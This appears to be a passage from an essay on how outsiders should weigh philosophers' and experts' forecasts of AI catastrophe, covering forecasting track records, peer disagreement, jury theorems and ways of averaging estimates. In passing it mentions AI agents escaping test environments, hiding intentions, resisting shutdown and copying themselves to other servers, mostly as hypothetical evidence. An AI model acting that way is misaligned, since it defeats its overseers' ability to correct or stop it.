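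AI Impacts' polls show a similar tendency to expect progress too late. Researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2061 in the 2016 poll, by 2059 in 2022, by 2047 in 2023 and by 2042 in 2024. Good forecasters change their estimates when new evidence arrives, but they shouldn't be able to predict the direction of the change. If they expected to choose an earlier date next year, they should choose an earlier date now. Three revisions in the same direction are what we would expect if researchers reacted too slowly to new evidence, though they don't prove it.

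The wording of a question can also make a panel's forecasts easy to misread. The institute asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI most resembled a scenario of rapid progress, and the average answer was 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but corrected the text after readers objected. An expert who is sure that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" and 77% something slower may still think rapid progress very unlikely.

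### The record of philosophers

Philosophers have made few predictions about AI that anyone can check, because most of their arguments include neither a specific outcome nor a date. The table lists seven claims that come closest to being checkable.

| Who and when | Claim | Situation in late 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chalmers, 2010 | Human-level AI before 2040 would be surprising | People disagree about whether it already exists | Open, but looks too cautious |
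| Dreyfus, 2012–13 | Discussing imminent superintelligence is misguided | No system is far better than people at nearly everything | Right so far, but "imminent" has no date |
| Bostrom, 2014 | AI researchers underestimate the chance that human-level AI will still not exist in 2075 or 2100 | Researchers now expect it sooner | Open, but looks too cautious |
| Searle, 2014 | A computer uprising is "not a real danger" | AI agents have attacked a company, but not to gain power over people | Open |
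| Wallace, 2021 | Developers are unlikely to instil goals with training data | Developers shape the behaviour of AI agents largely through training | Looks wrong |
| Thorstad, 2021 | A 20% chance of strong incentives to build powerful AI agents by 2070 | Companies compete to sell agents that carry out long tasks | Looks too low |
| Landgrebe and Smith, 2022 | Machines will never match human intelligence | AI systems can do far more, but nobody has agreed on a test | Can't be scored |

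Chalmers's claim shows that a prediction can be hard to score even when it includes a date. He meant AI at least as intelligent as an average human. In the Cybernews poll, 22% of researchers said that artificial general intelligence already exists, under a definition that requires matching a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. If they are right, AI has already reached the level that Chalmers would have been surprised to see before 2040. But most of their colleagues disagree, and more than half of the respondents thought that reaching AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough.

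Dreyfus has a mixed record on AI in general. He lost a game of chess to a computer program in 1967, and a computer beat the world champion thirty years later, so anyone who took his arguments to mean that machines couldn't play chess well was wrong. His criticism of programs that apply rules to symbols held up better, since today's leading AI systems are neural networks.

Philosophers, like engineers, have mostly expected AI to progress more slowly than it did, including some who were very worried about it, such as Bostrom. So we can't assume that people who fear a catastrophe exaggerate how fast AI will improve, or that those who expected slow progress saw no danger.

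Seven claims are too few to rank philosophers against anyone else, and three of them can't yet be clearly judged right or wrong. They also aren't a random sample, since people tend to remember a philosopher's boldest statements. AI researchers and superforecasters have at least answered the same dated questions. If philosophers joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel as a separate group, a few years of answers would show more about how well they forecast than sixty years of published arguments.

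### From benchmarks to extinction

Suppose a philosopher correctly predicts every AI benchmark result for five years and also puts the risk of extinction from AI at 20%. Her record is a reason to trust her about how fast AI systems will improve, but a much weaker reason to trust her about what those systems will do or whether people could stop them, because predicting benchmark results didn't test her judgment on either question.

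Someone might think there is a 30% chance that AI will become extremely powerful and a 10% chance that it would then destroy or disempower humanity. Multiplying these gives an overall risk of 3%. If she has repeatedly underestimated AI progress, she might raise the first figure to 90%, which triples the overall risk to 9%. But however fast AI improves, her estimate of the overall risk can't exceed 10% unless she also raises the second figure.

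She may have reasons to do that. Faster progress leaves people less time to learn how to make AI safe, which would raise the second figure. It could also give researchers better tools for studying AI systems, which would lower the figure. The benchmark results alone don't justify either change.

Waiting also won't show who is right about extinction. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk between now and 2100 at 1%, another puts it at 20%, and each thinks the risk is the same from year to year. The first would expect a 99.9% chance of humanity surviving the next ten years, and the second a 97% chance. If humanity survives those years, the odds that the first forecaster is right rather than the second rise by only about 3%.

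Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI engineer who is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be falsifiable, and compares claims that aren't to "religious arguments". This is a fair objection to someone who predicts extinction but won't name any earlier event that would count against the prediction. It applies equally to confident claims that the risk is small, since Thorstad's estimate of one in five million is no easier to test than Soares's estimate of more than 77%.

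Forecasters can make their views easier to test by also predicting events on the way to a catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* includes one such forecast, relevant to accumulative risk. Experts gave a roughly 25% chance that two more of the world's largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. For decisive risk, forecasters could predict how often AI agents will break out of their test environments, or whether an escaped agent will try to keep itself running.

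Unlike benchmarks of ability, such questions would test part of the second premise. Someone who thinks that powerful systems will usually seek more power should expect weaker systems to try it when they have the chance, and should become less confident if they don't. Even a perfect forecasting record would leave some doubt, because systems may behave differently once they can hide their intentions. But people who had predicted such behavior correctly for several years would be better guides to the risk than people who had only predicted benchmark scores.

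## What to infer from philosophers' agreement or disagreement

Philosophers have no forecasting record that would show how far to trust them about AI. Even with every answer from a good poll of philosophers, an outsider who hasn't studied the arguments would still have to decide what to conclude about the risk. The same problem arises on a small scale in peer disagreement, which is disagreement between people who are equally well informed and equally able to judge.

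### Two philosophers at 1% and 30%

Suppose one philosopher puts the risk at 1% and a colleague puts it at 30%. They have read the same papers, and neither has reason to think the other less careful. According to the equal weight view, each should give the other's opinion as much weight as her own, so both should move to 15.5%. The philosopher Adam Elga defends this view, and Kelly (2011) opposes it in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*.

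Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, defends something close to it. In his best-known example, two friends divide a restaurant bill in their heads. They do this often and have been equally accurate in the past, but this time one gets $43 each and the other gets $45. Christensen thinks each should now give the two answers roughly equal credence. Neither can discount the other's answer just because it differs from their own, since that relies on the calculation in dispute. The reason has to be independent of that calculation. If one friend had said $450, which is more than the whole bill, the other could discount her answer because she evidently hadn't done the simplest check. Similarly, the philosopher at 1% can discount her colleague's estimate if she learns that he multiplied his premises wrongly, but not just because 30% seems far too high to her.

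Defenders of equal weight have a good argument against people who favour their own opinion. Suppose the two philosophers disagree about a hundred forecasts whose outcomes are not yet known. If the first is entitled to be 70% confident that she is right each time, she should expect to be right in about 70 cases. She could then conclude that she is the better forecaster without checking any results, which is absurd.

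Kelly objects that the equal weight view makes the evidence irrelevant once people have formed opinions about it. Suppose the evidence supports a risk of 3%, but both philosophers misread it and arrive at 20% and 40%. On the equal weight view, they should settle on 30% when they meet, and 30% then becomes reasonable for them to believe. Kelly thinks this makes reasonable belief too easy to come by. In his own example, the evidence supports 30%, and two people who started at 70% and 90% settle on 80%.

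He prefers the total evidence view, which says people should consider both the original evidence and the fact that a capable colleague read it differently. If the evidence supports 1%, the philosopher at 1% should still move up a little, because she may have made a mistake she can't see, while her colleague at 30% should move down a lot. Both would end up between 1% and 15.5%. If the evidence supports 30%, both should end up between 15.5% and 30%. This advice is hard to follow because each philosopher believes the evidence supports her own figure and will expect the other to do most of the moving.

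The dispute matters much less to an outsider. Kelly accepts that for someone who knows only the two opinions, and not the evidence behind them, splitting the difference is at least as reasonable as anything else. So both sides would allow the outsider to start at about 15.5%. If she then reads the arguments, Kelly would have her take those into account too, and she might end up far from the midpoint.

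It is less clear that the two philosophers are peers. In another of Christensen's examples, two weather forecasters have equally good scores on a long series of past predictions, but nobody has a score for predicting extinction. The philosophers may also disagree about much else that bears on AI, such as whether a machine can have goals or whether intelligence would lead it to correct a bad goal. Each may then think that the other is usually wrong about such things and so isn't a peer on this question. This reasoning makes it too easy to dismiss anyone with a different outlook, but it explains why people in real disputes rarely settle on the midpoint between their views.

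Philosophers also disagree about how to respond to disagreement. Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, points out that not everyone believes the equal weight view, so anyone who does should become less confident of it. *More Hope for Conciliationism* is more sympathetic. It leaves open whether evidence of our own fallibility should change what we believe about the world, but argues that if it should, we probably ought to move towards our peers' opinions.

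### When many philosophers agree

The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet showed that a majority vote can be much more reliable than the individual voters. Suppose each person has a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their mistakes are independent. The majority in a group of three is right about 65% of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98% of the time. But if each person has only a 40% chance, the majority in the group of 101 is right about 2% of the time. The result, known as Condorcet's jury theorem, requires competence (people do better than chance) and independence.

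It also requires a question with an objectively correct answer, as Dietrich and Spiekermann explain in *Jury Theorems*. "Will AI cause an existential catastrophe by 2100?" has one, once we define "catastrophe". But a philosopher who puts the risk at 30% would vote "no", so even a unanimous "no" wouldn't show that the risk is low. A pollster could instead ask whether the evidence justifies a probability above 1%. That assumes the evidence justifies some probabilities and not others, and the answer may be unclear near the threshold. Kelly, for example, thinks more than one level of confidence can be reasonable given the same evidence.

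Disagreement among philosophers limits how competent they can be. When they split evenly on a yes-or-no question, only half of them can be right. Among the philosophers who chose one of the two main answers to Newcomb's problem in the 2020 PhilPapers survey, at most 56% can be right. Wide agreement would be consistent with greater competence but wouldn't prove it, because everyone could be making the same mistake. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke 2025) examined panels of experts whose estimates could later be compared with the facts, and found that agreement within a panel did not predict how well it did.

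Independence is even harder to achieve. Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that it is in tension with competence. With AI risk, for example, a philosopher who reads the main books and papers becomes better informed, but also comes under the same influences as everyone else who has read them. Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that larger groups tend to be more reliable, but that the idea that huge groups are infallible rests on unjustified assumptions. According to their entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a fairly small group does best under some jury theorems.

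If philosophers' answers were independent of one another, a poll could make us far more confident of a claim about AI than any poll should. Suppose 80 of 100 philosophers say that the evidence justifies a probability above 1%, and each has a 60% chance of being right. Each "yes" would multiply the odds in favour of that claim by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each "no" would cancel one "yes". The remaining 60 "yes" answers would multiply the odds by 1.5 to the power of 60, which is about 37 billion.

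### A hundred opinions that count as five

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a group of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, n people make estimates with equally large errors, and the errors of any two people have the same correlation, r. The average of their estimates is then as precise as the average of this many independent estimates:

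effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula comes from comparing variances, which measure how widely errors spread. If each person's error has variance v and the errors are independent, the average of m estimates has variance v/m. If each pair of errors instead has a positive correlation r, the average of n estimates has variance v × (1 + (n − 1)r)/n, which is larger than v/n because the errors cancel out less. Setting the two variances equal and solving for m gives the effective number.

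| Philosophers polled | r = 0 | r = 0.05 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 19.6 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

If the correlation between philosophers' errors, r, is 0.2, a hundred philosophers provide about as much evidence as five independent ones, and polling another 900 adds almost nothing. The effective number of independent opinions can never exceed 1/r. Ten philosophers whose errors correlate at only 0.05 provide more evidence than a thousand whose errors correlate at 0.2, so a pollster would gain more by finding people with different backgrounds than by finding more people. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* similarly concludes that consulting many experts is often not worth the effort.

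Nobody knows the right value of r, which measures how strongly philosophers' errors about AI are correlated, because we can't observe errors about a catastrophe that may or may not happen. Agreement by itself doesn't reveal r, since people also agree when they are all correct.

Shared teachers are one likely source of correlation between philosophers' views. Kelly quotes the Oxford philosopher G. A. Cohen on the distinction between truths that depend only on the meanings of words and truths that depend on the world. Nearly all the philosophers of his generation who trained at Oxford thought the distinction important, while most of those who trained at Harvard rejected it. Cohen couldn't believe this was an accident. The shared funding and networks behind much of the work on AI risk could have a similar effect.

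If correlation makes the hundred philosophers in the poll count as five, the 80% who said "yes" amount to four votes against one, which multiplies the odds by about 3.4 instead of 37 billion. Someone who started at even odds should then be about 77% confident that the evidence justifies a probability above 1%. This is a rough guide, because the formula applies to averages of estimates, not votes, and the 60% is an assumption. But it suggests that a strong majority should change an outsider's mind somewhat, and that she should still want to know what the arguments are.

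### Turning many estimates into one

A poll that asked for probabilities would raise the further problem of how to combine them. Suppose five philosophers answer 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%. The mean is 15.2% and the median is 5%. A third method converts each probability into odds by dividing it by the probability that there is no catastrophe. It then takes the geometric mean of the odds (the fifth root of their product) and converts it back into a probability, which is about 4%. The table also shows what happens when one philosopher gives a more extreme answer.

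| Estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20%, 50% | 15.2% | 5% | 4.0% |
| The same, with 95% instead of 50% | 24.2% | 5% | 7.1% |
| The same, with 0.00002% instead of 0.1% | 15.2% | 5% | 0.8% |

If exactly one of the five has the right probability and the outsider thinks each is equally likely to be that person, her own probability should be the mean of the five. The mean also gives weight to high estimates, which matters when the outcome would be so bad. But it hardly changes if someone says one in five million instead of one in a thousand, and a few very high answers can dominate it.

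The median is the safest choice if some respondents misread the question or answer carelessly, because one extreme answer can't move it far. For the same reason, it loses information. Two of the five philosophers put the risk at 20% or more, but the median would be the same if they had said 6%.

The geometric mean of the odds treats differences as ratios, so the step from 0.1% to 1% counts for about as much as the step from 1% to 9%. It also gives the same result whether the outsider averages the estimates before or after accounting for new evidence. Suppose the five learn something that is three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, so each should triple their odds. The geometric mean of the new odds gives 11%, the same as tripling the odds behind the original 4%. The arithmetic mean gives 27% if the five revise their estimates before the outsider averages them, but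 35% if she averages first and then revises the result.

The weakness of this method is that one very confident sceptic can outweigh everybody else. In the last row of the table, changing a single answer cuts the result to a fifth, and an answer of exactly zero would make the result zero. For the four academic philosophers who reviewed Carlsmith's report, the mean is 4.4%, the median is 2.75% and the geometric mean of the odds is 0.2%. The last figure is so low almost entirely because of Thorstad's estimate.

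Even "splitting the difference" is therefore ambiguous, since halfway between 1% and 30% is 15.5% by the arithmetic mean but about 6% by the geometric mean of the odds. The choice of method doesn't matter here to an outsider who only wants to know whether the risk exceeds one in a thousand, because every method gives a higher figure, but it does matter to a government deciding how many billions to spend. The government would do better to look at the whole distribution and ask why the estimates differ than to pick a method and trust the result.

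### Two common inferences

Philosophers' disagreement about the risk does not give everyone else a reason to ignore it, although some people argue that it does. If five engineers inspected a bridge and estimated the chance that it would collapse this year at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%, their disagreement would not make people willing to drive across it. An outsider who puts the risk from AI below one in a thousand has to be nearly certain that the high estimates are wrong. If one philosopher says 30%, for example, she can give that estimate no more than a one in 300 chance of being right, even if she counts every other answer as zero.

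An even split has the same implication. If philosophers divide equally over whether the risk is at least 1%, the outsider might suspend judgement and give that claim a 50% chance of being true. A 50% chance that the risk is at least 1% makes the overall risk at least 0.5%, so suspending judgement isn't the same as assuming that the claim is false.

This argument has a limit, because some people will give a high probability to almost anything. If a stranger announces that the bridge will certainly collapse because he dreamed about it, his estimate doesn't belong in the average. A sceptic can say that the high estimates of AI risk should be left out too, but has to show what is wrong with the reasons behind them, which takes more than pointing to the disagreement. A more modest sceptic can say, correctly, that wide disagreement makes philosophers' opinions weak evidence. This gives outsiders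 a reason to look for better evidence, but not to assume that the risk is close to zero.

Conversely, the fact that serious philosophers are worried does not show that the risk is high. A worried philosopher may still think a catastrophe improbable, and might sign the statement on extinction while estimating the chance at 1%. Worried philosophers are also easier to notice than unworried ones, and in a profession of several thousand people, a few dozen would probably be worried whether or not they had good reason. Suppose there is a 90% chance of finding 30 worried philosophers if the risk is negligible, and a 99% chance if it is serious. Finding them then multiplies the odds that the risk is serious by only 1.1.

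The names may still give the outsider a reason to read what these philosophers wrote. If a philosopher she respects takes an argument seriously, it is less likely to contain an obvious mistake. That is evidence about the argument's quality, but she would learn more by checking the premises.

### Whether philosophers will converge

Philosophers rarely settle their disputes, as the small shifts between the two PhilPapers surveys suggest. One reason is that a philosopher who finds the conclusion of a valid argument unbelievable can reject a premise instead, and an experiment can seldom show that she was wrong to do so. When a question becomes reliably testable, it often moves to another field, as many philosophical questions moved to physics and psychology.

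AI risk should be partly different, because researchers can test some of the claims behind it, such as whether AI systems resist being switched off. Philosophers who follow the evidence should move closer to agreement on these claims. They have less reason to agree on whether happy AI successors would make human extinction acceptable, since no experiment would settle that.

Even good evidence may leave philosophers far apart on the overall risk. The philosophers at 1% and 30% might both think that an AI system is three times as likely to copy itself to another company's servers to avoid shutdown if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. If they saw this happen, the first should move to 2.9% and the second to 56%, which widens the gap between them in percentage points. Evidence that is three times as likely if no catastrophe is coming should instead move them to 0.3% and 12.5%. Only very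 strong evidence would bring them close together. For example, evidence that is a thousand times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't should move them to 91% and 99.8%.

Anyone who surveys the same philosophers every few years should look at whether their estimates of the risk rise or fall, as well as how far apart they are. If both the worried and the unworried raise their estimates after an incident, they at least agree that it is evidence of greater risk. If the worried raise theirs and the unworried lower theirs, the two groups disagree about how to read the evidence, and further incidents could drive them further apart.
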